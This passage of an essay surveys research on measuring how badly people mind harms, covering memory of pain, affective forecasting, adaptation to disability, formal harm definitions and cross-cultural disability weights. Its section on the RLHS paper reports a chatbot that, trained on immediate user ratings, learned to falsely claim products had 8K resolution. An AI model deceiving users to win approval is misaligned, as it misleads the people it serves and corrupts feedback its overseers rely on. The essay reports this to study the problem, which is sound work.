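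The results support the peak-end rule more strongly on the neglect of duration than on the special weight of endings. Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.33 with the final pain and 0.56 with the average pain, but at only 0.10 with the length of the procedure. In a trial on breathlessness during exercise, *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, the worst moment explained 43% of the variation in what people recalled, and adding the last moment explained no more. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes earlier studies in which peaks and endings predicted people's judgements less well after several weeks, and the end of a day hardly affected how people rated the day. The special weight of endings therefore looks doubtful outside short, intense episodes.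 The neglect of duration matters more for a system learning about harm.

If Ines's wrist hurt for twelve weeks instead of six, she might remember the two injuries as about equally bad. A system that learned severity from memories would then estimate little benefit from getting her treated sooner. It might also favor adding mild pain to the end of an unpleasant treatment. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* examines the ethics of this practice. A safer method is to collect ratings during the experience and add them up over time, although this assumes that an hour rated 4 is as bad as two hours rated 2.

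### Predicting distress

People who have never had an injury can only forecast how it would feel. The best-known finding about such forecasts is that people expect to be upset for longer than they are. *Immune neglect* (1998), by Daniel Gilbert and co-authors, reports six studies of this error, covering events such as the end of a relationship, an election defeat and rejection by an employer. Macmillan Learning's *Predicting Emotions* describes two of these studies. In one, students in relationships expected to be quite unhappy two months after a break-up, but students who had broken up some time before were not that unhappy. In the other, academics expected that failing to get tenure, a permanent post, would make them much less happy for years, but those who had failed several years earlier were about as happy as those who had succeeded.

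Gilbert and his co-authors explain this with a "psychological immune system", the mental processes that make bad events easier to bear. People are unaware of these processes, so they don't allow for them. They also focus on the event and forget everything else that will occupy them, as *Using emotion to guide decisions* notes.

A weakness of these comparisons is that the people making the forecasts are not the people who went through the event. For example, students whose relationships had ended may have been less attached to their partners to begin with.

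A second criticism is that people may misunderstand the question. Linda Levine, Heather Lench and co-authors argue in *Accuracy and artifact* (2012) that people can predict quite accurately how strongly they will feel about an event. Researchers often ask how people will feel in general after the event, but people may think they are being asked how they will feel about the event itself. Suppose Ines correctly predicts that her distress will be 80 out of 100 whenever she thinks about her stolen bicycle. If she thinks about it for a tenth of the day and feels no distress the rest of the time, her distress averages 8. A researcher who compared her prediction with this average would conclude that she had overestimated her distress tenfold, even though she was predicting how she would feel when thinking about the theft.

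Timothy Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and her co-authors had left out many contrary studies, miscoded some of those they included, and merged experimental conditions designed to have opposite effects. The dispute is mainly about how intense people expect their feelings to be. Wilson and Gilbert say their critics allow that people may overestimate how long the feelings last. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* cites some studies in which people underestimated their feelings and others in which they predicted them accurately.

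Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, avoid the problem of comparing different people by comparing each person's forecasts with that person's later reports. They asked 209 people to forecast their negative feelings, such as sadness and anxiety, for the coming week and, each day, for the next day. Their phones prompted them nine times a day to say how they felt at that moment, and they also rated each day and the whole week afterwards.

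| Negative feeling, out of 100 | Week | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 39.7 | 29.5 |
| Remembered afterwards | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| Felt at the time | 23.7 | 23.7 |

People's forecasts for the next day matched their memories of it almost exactly, but both were higher than the ratings they gave during the day. A researcher who compared the forecasts only with the memories would have thought them nearly perfect. The ratings given during the day may be a little low, because people answered only about 71% of the prompts and may have ignored the phone when they were most upset.

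The forecasts were more useful for comparing days than for predicting how bad each day would be. When someone expected a day to be 10 points worse than their usual forecast, it tended to be only about 2.5 points worse. These were ordinary weeks, so we can't infer from them how wrong Ines would be about a broken wrist. But the results suggest that a system could trust people's forecasts of which of two things will feel worse more than their forecasts of how much worse.

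### Getting used to a disability

Permanent injuries are a harder test, since people have years to adapt. In a famous 1978 study, Philip Brickman and co-authors asked people who had been paralysed in accidents how happy they were. Their answers averaged 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.82 for a control group. The paralysed group was clearly less happy, although writers often cite the study as proof that people adapt fully to paralysis. The researchers also had no record of how happy the paralysed people had been before their accidents.

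Longitudinal studies record the same people's wellbeing before and after a change. In 2007, Richard Lucas used two large national surveys, one German and one British, to follow people who became disabled. In the German survey, he could observe 679 of them for about seven years before they became disabled and about seven years after. Their life satisfaction dropped by a moderate to large amount and recovered very little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee analysed the same British survey in 2008 and estimated that people recovered 30% to 50% of the lost wellbeing, with less recovery from more severe disabilities. The results must differ partly because the researchers defined disability and modelled recovery differently.

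People also adapt to some conditions more than others. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* argues that people underestimate how bad problems are when they are hard to adapt to, and names mental illness and chronic pain as the most likely cases. A system therefore shouldn't correct for people's errors by reducing every forecast by the same percentage, because that would make chronic pain look milder than it is.

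### The public and the patients

People who have a condition usually rate it as less bad than the public does, because they adapt to it more than outsiders expect. In a 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance, members of the public gave life on kidney dialysis a value of 0.39, where 0 is death and 1 is full health. Dialysis patients gave it 0.56. As disability weights, these values would be 0.61 and 0.44.

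The main argument for using patients' ratings is that patients know what dialysis is like. In 2005, Jason Riis and co-authors prompted dialysis patients and healthy people to report their moods at random moments for a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people had expected them to be. Public ratings can also be unfair to disabled people, whose lives count for less when other people misjudge what those lives are like.

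There are also arguments for using the public's ratings. Members of the public could still avoid the condition, and they pay for preventing it. A government that used only the ratings of people who had adapted might conclude that preventing paralysis was hardly worth the money. Patients' ratings may also be misleading. Dylan Smith and co-authors found that people who had once had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to a bag outside the body, rated life with one lower than people who still had one did. Inexperience can't explain the former patients' low ratings, though they may have misremembered what living with a colostomy was like.

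The right rating depends partly on how long the condition lasts. Suppose outsiders give a condition a severity of 0.6, long-term patients give it 0.3, and its true severity falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.3 over the first two years. Over 40 years, the total is

0.45 × 2 + 0.3 × 38 = 12.3

The outsiders' rating would give 24 and the patients' rating 12, so the patients' rating is nearly right. But if the condition clears up after three months, its severity averages about 0.58 during that time, so the outsiders' rating is nearly right and the patients' rating is about half what it should be.

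This calculation counts only how bad the condition is to live with at each moment, and people care about more than that. The dialysis patients' value of 0.56 came from a time trade-off, so on average they would have given up 44% of their remaining years to be healthy. Riis's patients, who were different people studied decades apart from that group, seemed about as happy as healthy people. Both results can be true, because someone can be in a good mood most of the day and still badly want working kidneys.

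When the two groups disagree, a system should find out why instead of simply averaging their ratings. If Ines rates dialysis at 0.39, a researcher could tell her what patients say about their daily lives and ask again. If she changes her answer, the first one was probably a mistaken forecast. If she doesn't, she may object to something that good moods don't make up for, such as depending on a hospital. A system deciding whether to expose her to a risk should then use her informed answer. For a patient who already has the condition, it should use the patient's own account of how well life is going. It should never justify injuring people on the grounds that they will adapt.

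### People who don't mind

A system could also make the opposite error and conclude that something is harmless because the people who suffer it don't complain. The economist Amartya Sen cites a 1944 survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen doubts that the widows were healthier, because women there were generally more deprived. He argues that people with little hope of improvement adjust their desires to what seems possible, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how they are doing.

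The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes a similar argument in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They hadn't protested, because they knew no other way to live and didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy. After a government programme told them about alternatives, they began to demand better services. Philosophers call preferences that have adjusted to poor conditions in this way "adaptive preferences". Nussbaum concludes that we need a standard that doesn't depend on what people currently want. She proposes a list of capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do or be, such as being well nourished and safe from violence.

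Critics reply that this is paternalistic, because somebody has to decide whose preferences don't count. Uma Narayan argues that women who accept restrictive customs often know what they are giving up and what they get in return. An outsider who treats them as deluded may take away the best option they have. Elizabeth Barnes raises a related problem about disability. If a disabled person says her life is good, someone can always call her preference adaptive, and then nothing she says could count as evidence. The same reasoning could be used to dismiss what the dialysis patients say.

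Nussbaum answers that governments should provide the capability and leave people free not to use it. Someone with plenty of food can still choose to fast. This answers much of the objection and suggests a reasonable rule for an AI system. If people have never known an alternative, the system should treat their not minding as weak evidence that nothing is wrong. It then has reason to tell them about clean water and help them get it, but not to force it on them. It should give much more weight to the views of people who have lived both ways, such as those who became disabled as adults.

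People may also not mind something because they don't know about it. If a stranger reads Ines's messages and she never finds out, measuring her feelings won't detect it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, so the betrayal can't be bad only because we discover it. A system can avoid paternalism here by asking Ines in advance how much she would mind a stranger reading her messages if she never found out, and using her answer.

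### Harm as falling below a default

These cases all raise the question of what to compare someone's situation with. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build the comparison into a formal definition. Each outcome has a utility u for the person, and there is a default utility d, roughly what she could reasonably expect. An event harms her if

1. the outcome's utility is below the default, u < d, and
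2. the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The first condition separates harming someone from failing to benefit her. If Ines's neighbour decides not to give her his spare bicycle, she is worse off than if he had, but she had no reason to expect the bicycle, so he hasn't harmed her.

The second condition uses a theory of causation that allows for backup causes. Suppose a second stranger would have read Ines's messages if the first hadn't. Ines would have lost her privacy anyway, so a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened implies that the first stranger did no harm. Beckers and his co-authors hold fixed the fact that the second stranger didn't read the messages. With that fixed, nobody would have read them if the first stranger hadn't, so he did harm her.

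In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three researchers measure harm roughly as the distance from the default down to the outcome. In their example, a doctor chooses between medication, which keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), and surgery, which either cures the patient (utility 1) or kills her (utility 0). If the surgery kills 10% of patients, its expected utility is 0.9, so a doctor who maximised expected utility would operate. The expected harm depends on the default.

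| Default | Harm from medication | Expected harm from surgery | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full health, d = 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | Surgery |
| Stable on medication, d = 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | Medication |

The full definition also limits the harm to what a different choice would have avoided. This lowers some of the figures but doesn't change either verdict.

Beckers and colleagues suggest the lower default for a patient who has been on the medication for some time and has got used to it. That is sensible for her, because she may not want to gamble with a life she finds acceptable. But the same reasoning would set a low default for Sen's widows, who were also used to their condition, and would imply that nobody harmed them by keeping them in it. The default therefore has to be based on something other than what a person is used to, and Beckers and colleagues deliberately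 give no general method for choosing it. They also leave open whose utility to use. They say we might use a parent's view of what is good for a child to decide whether the parent harms the child by refusing ice cream. People who disagree about paternalism can therefore also disagree about which utility to put into the formula.

A rival definition, proposed by Jonathan Richens and co-authors in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), compares the outcome with what a default action would have produced, instead of with a default utility. They object that an action can cause an outcome below the default utility without intuitively being a harm. Beckers and his co-authors reply that if the default action is to leave patients untreated, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Both definitions depend heavily on the default, which a developer would have to choose before using any data about dislikes.

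### Judging with hindsight

Showing people what happens next can correct some mistaken forecasts. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to training chatbots. Developers usually collect ratings straight after a conversation, when the user has to guess how the advice will turn out. A chatbot trained on those ratings can score well by making people too optimistic. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses another AI model to simulate what the user does next and the outcome, which the evaluator sees before judging. The simulation can be wrong, but if the simulating model doesn't see the chatbot's claims, exaggerating them doesn't improve the chatbot's ratings.

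Liang and colleagues tested this with shopping advice. A user needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see the specifications. A larger language model played the users and evaluators during training. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the users' real results got worse, and the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

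The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the finished chatbots. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product. The results score was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that failed the requirement, and up to 1 for the cheapest one that met it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
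|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at once, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Results score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

No one could tell from the immediate ratings whether a chatbot had misled people. This is strong evidence for waiting before asking people for ratings, at least where the outcome is a fact they can check. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

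Injuries are a harder case than televisions. A simulation could correct a mistaken belief by showing Ines that her wrist would keep her from typing for six weeks, but she would still have to imagine the pain. If the system asked her a year after the injury, her answer would also depend on what she remembered and how far she had adapted. If an assistant read her messages and she never found out, she could look back on its help with complete satisfaction, unless the simulation also showed her what the assistant had done.

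## Do severity measurements hold across cultures?

Researchers who study dislikes usually question people in one country, often the United States. Developers of an assistant that people use worldwide would need to know whether the severities it learned in one place also hold in another.

People in two places can agree on which things are bad, which are worse, and how much worse they are. The invented severities below are for two towns that agree completely on which harms are bad and how to rank them.

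| Harm | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen bicycle | 1 | 10 |
| Messages read | 2 | 20 |
| Broken wrist | 5 | 30 |
| Lost hand | 100 | 100 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, but losing a hand is 100 times as bad as losing a bicycle in Town A and only 10 times as bad in Town B. Suppose an assistant can either let a thief take a bicycle or stop him in a way that has a 5% chance of somebody losing a hand. The expected severity of that risk is 0.05 × 100 = 5 in both towns. The assistant should therefore let the thief go in Town A, where the theft has a severity of 1, and stop him in Town B, where it has a severity of 10.

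Researchers often report a Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It stays the same if we multiply all of one town's severities by ten or add 50 to each. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the harms, so for these two towns it is exactly 1. Neither can show that people agree on how much worse one harm is than another.

### One health survey in many countries

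Health surveys give the best evidence, because researchers have repeated nearly the same survey in many countries. For the 2010 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, Salomon and colleagues used respondents' comparisons from each of five countries to place 108 health states on a scale, then compared each country's results with those from all respondents combined. The correlation was at least 0.9 in every country except Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. A summary of the study concludes that worries about variation between settings "may be overstated".

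The groups agreed closely on order. The Tanzanian respondents had the least schooling on average and nearly all the web respondents had gone beyond secondary school, yet the two sets of positions correlated at 0.89. But comparing a country with a total that includes its own answers makes the agreement look stronger than it is. In the later European survey by Haagsma and colleagues, the Dutch results correlated at 0.941 with the pooled results of all four countries, but at only 0.894 with Sweden's, 0.867 with Hungary's and 0.855 with Italy's.

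The 2010 comparison also couldn't test whether countries agree on how large the differences in severity are. Salomon and colleagues put each country's positions on a common scale before plotting them, which removes differences in spread between countries. Differences in spread would have been ambiguous anyway, since inconsistent answers also shrink the gaps between positions.

### Twofold differences

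Severity weights from different populations can correlate strongly and still differ widely for individual health states. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) reports a web survey of the same kind, answered by 37,318 people in Japan. The Spearman correlation between the Japanese weights and those of the 2013 global edition was 0.88. But the weights differed by more than a factor of two for 55 of the 226 health states in both sets, and by more than a factor of three for 23 of those 55.

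| Health state | Global, 2013 edition | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Amputated toe | 0.006 | 0.080 |
| Amputated finger or fingers | 0.005 | 0.063 |
| Broken forearm bone, short term | 0.028 | 0.081 |
| Mild depression | 0.145 | 0.060 |
| Blindness | 0.187 | 0.427 |
| Moderate depression | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Kidney dialysis | 0.571 | 0.278 |

Mild depression is about five times as bad as a broken wrist like Ines's on the global weights, but less bad than the wrist on the Japanese weights. Blindness and moderate depression also reverse order. So a correlation of 0.88 across 226 health states doesn't guarantee that two countries agree on which of two harms is worse.

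Some of the most striking ratios between Japanese and global weights are unreliable, because a small change in a weight close to zero can change the ratio a lot. The Japanese weight for lost fingers is over 12 times the global one, but in the 2010 edition the global weight was 0.030, half the Japanese figure. The difference for toes is more reliable, because the global weight was low in both editions and the 2013-style uncertainty intervals, 0.002–0.012 for the global weight and 0.052–0.114 for the Japanese one, are far apart.

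The pattern repeats in China. He, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can global or national disability weights represent provincial level?*, collected 39,446 questionnaires in Anhui province. The resulting disability weights correlated at 0.871 with the global weights and 0.861 with the Japanese ones, but in each comparison about a fifth of the health states had weights that differed at least twofold. Anhui's weights were much closer to those of eight other Chinese provinces, with correlations of 0.985 or more. The share of health states that differed at least twofold ranged from 2% for neighbouring Henan to 11% for Sichuan.

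Even within Europe, surveys can produce similar rankings of health conditions but different severity weights. The weights in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* correlate at 0.942 with those from the earlier four-country survey, but 76 of 140 fall outside the European uncertainty intervals. That count overstates the disagreement, because an interval can be narrow and the Dutch estimates are uncertain too. The ten years between the surveys may also explain some of the difference. But Dutch people made up about a quarter of the European sample, which should have made the two sets of weights more alike.

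### Deafness in Korea and ear pain in Cape Town

Two other surveys found even larger gaps, but their results are harder to interpret. In South Korea, Ock and colleagues found a weight of 0.669 for complete hearing loss, compared with 0.033 in the 2010 global edition and 0.215 in the 2013 edition. The 2010 figure is the fairer comparison because that edition and the Korean survey both used the short description, which left out isolation.

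The twentyfold difference is less surprising because the two scales differ. The 0.669 comes from the comparisons that included death and full health, and those comparisons gave high weights to almost every state. Only 30% of the 220 shared states had a weight below 0.4, compared with 85.5% in the global study. Three other methods in the same project put complete hearing loss at 0.350, 0.398 and 0.701.

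The order of the states is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the scale. In the 2010 global weights, complete hearing loss was rated milder than a recently broken forearm bone (0.033 against 0.065). In the Korean weights it was rated worse (0.669 against 0.421), and nearly as bad as blindness. Korean respondents may have thought of the isolation deafness can cause without being reminded of it. If so, much of the gap comes from what people imagined when they read the description, and the two groups might agree if they read a fuller description of a deaf person's life.

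The Cape Town survey casts the most doubt on the idea that severity is the same across cultures. For *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) interviewed 677 people in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb. Fewer than a quarter had finished school. Ear pain got a weight of 0.486, compared with 0.013 in the 2013 global edition. Across 51 health states, the correlation with the global weights was only 0.44.

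Some of the results are hard to believe. Blindness came out milder than moderately impaired vision, and moderate dementia milder than mild dementia. Losing both arms, with treatment, had a weight of 0.058, while losing one arm had a weight of 0.254. The interviewers spoke English, though some respondents spoke Afrikaans at home.

The researchers also asked each person one time trade-off question, about giving up years of life to be healthy. For ten conditions, the severities from these answers were negatively correlated with those from the comparisons. For example, a treated spinal injury at the neck was the worst of the ten in the time trade-off, at 0.700, and an untreated leg amputation was among the mildest, at 0.052. In the comparisons, the amputation was worse, at 0.504 against 0.306 for the spinal injury. At least one of the two methods must have failed badly in Lavender Hill, so we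 can't conclude from the survey whether people there really mind ear pain more than others do. The survey does show that a questionnaire that works in one place can fail in another, and an AI system given only the finished table couldn't detect the failure.

### A borrowed scale

In all these surveys except the Korean one, the researchers used the global study's weights, or the answers behind them, to turn positions into weights. The national tables can therefore differ from the global one on particular illnesses, but not on the overall scale. If people in Japan thought every illness was twice as bad, relative to death, as people elsewhere do, the Japanese table would not show it.

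The Japanese researchers had tried to set the scale themselves with the questions about health programmes, but about half the respondents chose each programme, however severe the illness. The European answers were only slightly more informative. When the second programme helped 10,000 people instead of 1,500, nearly seven times as many, the share choosing it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. Because the answers depended so little on the number of people helped, they are weak evidence of how bad the illness is.

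A borrowed scale can also create differences where none exist. In Anhui, mild anaemia and mildly impaired distance vision had weights less than a third of those in nearly all the other provinces, and less than a third of those an earlier national study had given for Anhui itself. He and colleagues suspect that their results differed from the national study's because of how answers were converted into weights. The national study used Chinese answers about health programmes for this step, while they used the global weights. A threefold difference between two countries could therefore also come from the conversion rather than from culture.

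### Harms that people do to each other

Health surveys leave out most of the harms on Ines's list, and there is less international evidence about those. Jialun Jiang and co-authors surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries for *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021). In every country, severity rose roughly exponentially from the mildest item to the worst, which means each step up the ranking multiplied severity by about the same factor. If the factor were 1.1, an item 30 places higher would be about 17 times as severe.

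Which items people rated as more or less severe varied significantly between countries, so this common curve could easily give a false impression of agreement. Two countries could have identical curves and disagree about where every item belongs on them. The curve's shape also depends on which items the researchers chose, since adding many very mild ones would lengthen its flat part. The countries share a tendency to treat a few kinds of content as far worse than the rest. That is useful for deciding how to analyse severity ratings, but a system can't learn from it how bad it would be to publish Ines's messages in any particular country.

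For *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts* (2023), Sarita Schoenebeck and co-authors surveyed nearly 4,000 people in 14 countries, most of them outside North America and Europe, about online harassment. Americans rated it as less harmful than people in any other country did. Sharing someone's sexual photos without consent got high harm ratings everywhere. The countries differed more about insults and rumours, and especially about damage to a family's reputation.

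Part of this pattern could come from how people use rating scales. People outside the United States may give higher numbers in general. If Americans already rate sexual photos near the top of the scale, this habit would mainly raise the ratings of milder harms such as insults. It can't easily explain why family reputation stood out among the other harms, though. The comparison of described patients avoids this problem because respondents choose between two people instead of giving a number. Surveys of harassment could use the same format.

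If the difference is real, a system trained on American ratings would underestimate how much a rumour could hurt someone elsewhere. An assistant looking for Ines's bicycle might tell her neighbours that a local teenager had been seen near the rack. This might mildly embarrass him in one place, but in another his whole family might suffer for it.

Societies also differ in how much the culprit's intention matters. In a 2016 study, Clark Barrett and co-authors asked people to judge wrongs such as theft and violence. The participants came from two Western communities and eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. People in every group gave some weight to intentions and mitigating circumstances, but the groups differed greatly in how much weight they gave them, and also differed in which kinds of wrong they considered them for.

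These were judgements of how bad the act was, so they belong in the third row of Ines's table, not the first. Someone who thinks a careless passer-by did as much wrong as an attacker might still suffer more from the attack. Gray and Wegner's experiment tested this directly and found that intended shocks hurt more, but it was done in only one country. The result may or may not hold in a society where people give intentions little weight.

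Data collected for AI systems only partly fill the gap. All the PluriHarms raters lived in the United States. D3CODE, a 2024 dataset by Aida Davani and co-authors, contains sentences rated for offensiveness by more than 4,000 people in 21 countries. Ratings varied substantially between regions, and the variation was related to the raters' moral values, which the researchers also measured. This makes D3CODE more informative than a dataset that records only nationality. But people can find a sentence offensive without being its target, so these ratings are a poor substitute for asking people how much they would mind something happening to them.

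### Why the answers differ

Two countries' severity tables could differ because people value different things or because a harm has different consequences in each country. The difference could also come from translation, who was surveyed, or how respondents tend to answer. A system should adapt to some of these causes and correct for others.

Some of the differences come from translation. In Japan, 4 of 28 conditions with several grades of severity came out in the wrong order. For example, a severe infection was rated milder (0.242) than a moderate one (0.424). Nomura et al. suspect the Japanese wording, even though they had checked it by having the descriptions translated back into English. In Anhui, complete hearing loss was rated milder (0.166) than severe hearing loss (0.288). He et al. connect this with a Chinese idiom about excess, but an unclear description seems more likely.

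However, mistranslating one description would affect only one health state, and the Japanese differences follow a broader pattern. States whose descriptions mentioned pain or problems with the senses tended to have higher weights in Japan than in the global study, while those that mentioned mental symptoms or substance use tended to have lower weights. In 1999, Bedirhan Üstün and co-authors found a similar pattern with a different method. They asked 241 health professionals, policymakers, patients and others in 14 countries to rank 17 conditions, and the Japanese participants ranked amputation and blindness relatively high and depression and drug dependence relatively low. That study averaged only about 17 people per country, so it couldn't establish much alone. But the two studies agree despite being 20 years apart, so it is reasonable to conclude that Japanese respondents see these conditions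 differently.

That still doesn't show that they dislike depression less. The survey asked who was healthier, and some people may regard depression more as unhappiness than as ill health. They could give it a low weight and still dread it. The question would then lack measurement invariance, and a system that used the Japanese weights as strengths of dislike would give too little weight to people's mental health in Japan. Asking people which condition they would rather avoid would settle the matter.

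The opposite may have happened with infertility in Anhui, where its weight was two to three times the global weight. As He and colleagues mention, an old saying holds that having no children is the worst way to fail one's parents. If respondents had this in mind, they were probably thinking about how infertility affects a person's life, even though the question was about health.

How closely countries agree also depends on who answers the survey. In a study in Zimbabwe that Neethling and colleagues describe, health professionals ranked 22 conditions in almost the same order as the experts behind the original global weights, with a correlation of 0.912. The professionals' correlation with the Zimbabwean public was only 0.341. Surveys that reach mainly educated people in every country could therefore make countries look more alike than they are. In the Japanese web survey, 46% of respondents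 had been to university, compared with 16% of the population. But education doesn't always have this effect. In the Netherlands, groups with different levels of schooling gave answers that correlated above 0.95.

The most important possibility for a system that avoids harm is that the same event really is worse in some places than in others. Losing a leg matters more to someone who can't get an artificial one. The surveys partly test this, because they describe some injuries both with and without treatment.

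| Loss of one leg | Global, 2013 edition | Japan | Cape Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| With treatment | 0.039 | 0.096 | 0.200 |
| Without treatment | 0.173 | 0.233 | 0.504 |

People everywhere thought the untreated amputation was much worse than the treated one. But the places still differ when the description states whether the person gets treatment, so access to treatment can't be the whole explanation. Respondents may have assumed other consequences based on where they live, such as whether a person with one leg could find work. Researchers could test this by adding those details to the description. If the national weights then moved closer together, the original gap came from what people had assumed.

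The same approach would work for rumours. Schoenebeck and co-authors found that people who trusted others less, or felt less safe in their neighbourhood, tended to rate harassment as more harmful. This may be because online threats are more likely to lead to violence where they live, or because distrustful people expect worse outcomes in general. Researchers could test these explanations with a survey that states what happens after the rumour spreads.

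Experiments can test explanations that a comparison of countries can't. In 2019, Rita McNamara and co-authors studied people on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where it is customary to avoid speculating about what others are thinking. Yasawans judged accidents that did harm more severely than failed attempts to do harm. When the researchers first got them to think about people's thoughts, they judged the failed attempts more severely. The difference between Yasawans and North Americans therefore seems to come at least partly from what people were paying attention to, which a few questions could change. An AI system that had recorded "intentions don't matter here" as a local value would have wrongly predicted the same people's judgments after those questions.

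Giving each country its own table of severities would preserve the translation errors and treat everyone in a country as alike. If a rumour does more damage in one country because relatives punish the person it concerns, it will do the same damage to an immigrant with such relatives anywhere else. The assistant looking for Ines's bicycle would learn more from how the teenager's family would react than from where he was born.

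## Do the measurements hold in new situations?

A table of severities made for Ines alone could still be wrong once her situation changes. Suppose an assistant has learned from her choices about earning money that she wants 35p to take an electric shock and 44p to give one to a stranger. The assistant might use the same prices when she stands to lose money instead.

Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, tested whether such prices hold in new situations. They had 80 students at Peking University trade money against shocks, as Crockett's deciders did. Each student made 240 choices, 60 in each of four conditions. The money was either a gain or a loss, and the shocks were either for the student or for an anonymous person next door. That person was actually another decider, who got shocks only from their own choices. The experimenters set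 each student's shocks at a level that student had rated 7 out of 10 for pain.

The researchers made the loss choices by rearranging the gain choices. For example, a choice between 10 shocks with ¥15 and 5 shocks with ¥10 became a choice between 10 shocks with a loss of ¥10 and 5 shocks with a loss of ¥15. In both versions, taking five more shocks leaves the student ¥5 better off. Someone with a fixed κ, the measure of harm aversion, would therefore choose the same way in both.

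The students chose the more painful option more often when they stood to lose money. Their κ was higher for a stranger's shocks than for their own when they stood to gain, as in the earlier British experiments, but the two didn't differ significantly when they stood to lose. The change between gains and losses was statistically significant, so the result isn't just a failure to detect a small difference. The same thing happened in the placebo session of a second experiment with 46 men.

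Loss aversion alone can't explain why the extra reluctance to hurt strangers disappeared. If a lost penny mattered twice as much to Ines as a gained one, her prices would fall to 17.5p and 22p, but her price for the stranger's shock would still be about a quarter higher than for her own. Zhang and colleagues think the difference comes from how people see the choice. The men in the second experiment were more likely to see the choice as harming someone when they would profit than when they would avoid a loss. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, made them see the loss version more as harming someone, and their extra reluctance to hurt strangers returned.

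A developer might try to correct for this reluctance by scaling down what people give up to spare strangers. A correction fitted to choices about gains would understate strangers' pain in choices about losses.

### A scorpion in the bedroom

The students knew what the shocks felt like, but a system will also meet outcomes that the person has never faced. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example that he very much doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had to run away from one, so nobody could learn this by watching him.

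Statistics about other people can fill some of these gaps. Spotify, for instance, predicts whether someone will like a band they have never heard. But many situations are too personal for comparisons with other people to help much, and there are no statistics about events that have never happened. The problem also grows as a system becomes more capable, because it can bring about more outcomes and has to know how people feel about them.

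De Font-Reaulx proposes predicting unknown values from known ones. He argues that people want many things for what they lead to. For example, Miriam values being vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. Standard inverse reinforcement learning might infer from her visit to the clinic that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It would then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu, or to predict that she would also take a pill that prevented it.

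His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person cares about o for its own sake. Each xᵢ is something else she cares about, and the impact is the difference that o makes to its expected value, using her own beliefs about the probabilities. Suppose Ines gives a scorpion sting a value of −40 and no sting a value of 0, and thinks a scorpion in her bedroom would have a 5% chance of stinging her. Without the scorpion, she has no chance of a sting. The impact is then

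0.05 × (−40) − 0 × (−40) = −2

De Font-Reaulx's main argument that this can work is that people do it all the time. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He also cites neuroscience studies that explain motivation as the brain computing expected values. He reports no experiment in which a system predicted anyone's values this way.

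The scorpion is also an easy case, because nearly everyone would give the same answer. It shows that people can predict what others dislike, but not how strongly. Ines might pay far more to get rid of the scorpion than a 5% chance of a sting would justify, because she finds scorpions horrifying. That horror belongs in r(o), which can't be worked out from her other values. Her beliefs may also be wrong, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a system should follow what a person wants or what she would want if she knew the facts.

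### Predicting one person's harm ratings

Language models make such predictions without an explicit formula. Li and colleagues tested how well models could predict each person's ratings in PluriHarms, the set of 150 requests that 100 Americans rated for harmfulness. They gave the models 100 requests as examples and tested them on the other 50. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, on the scale from 0 to 100.

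| Predictor | Information about the raters | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, yes or no | None | 40.3 |
| Random guessing | None | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Average ratings of the 100 examples | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | A written summary of the person's values | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | The person's own ratings of the examples | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | The person's own ratings of the examples | 19.5 |

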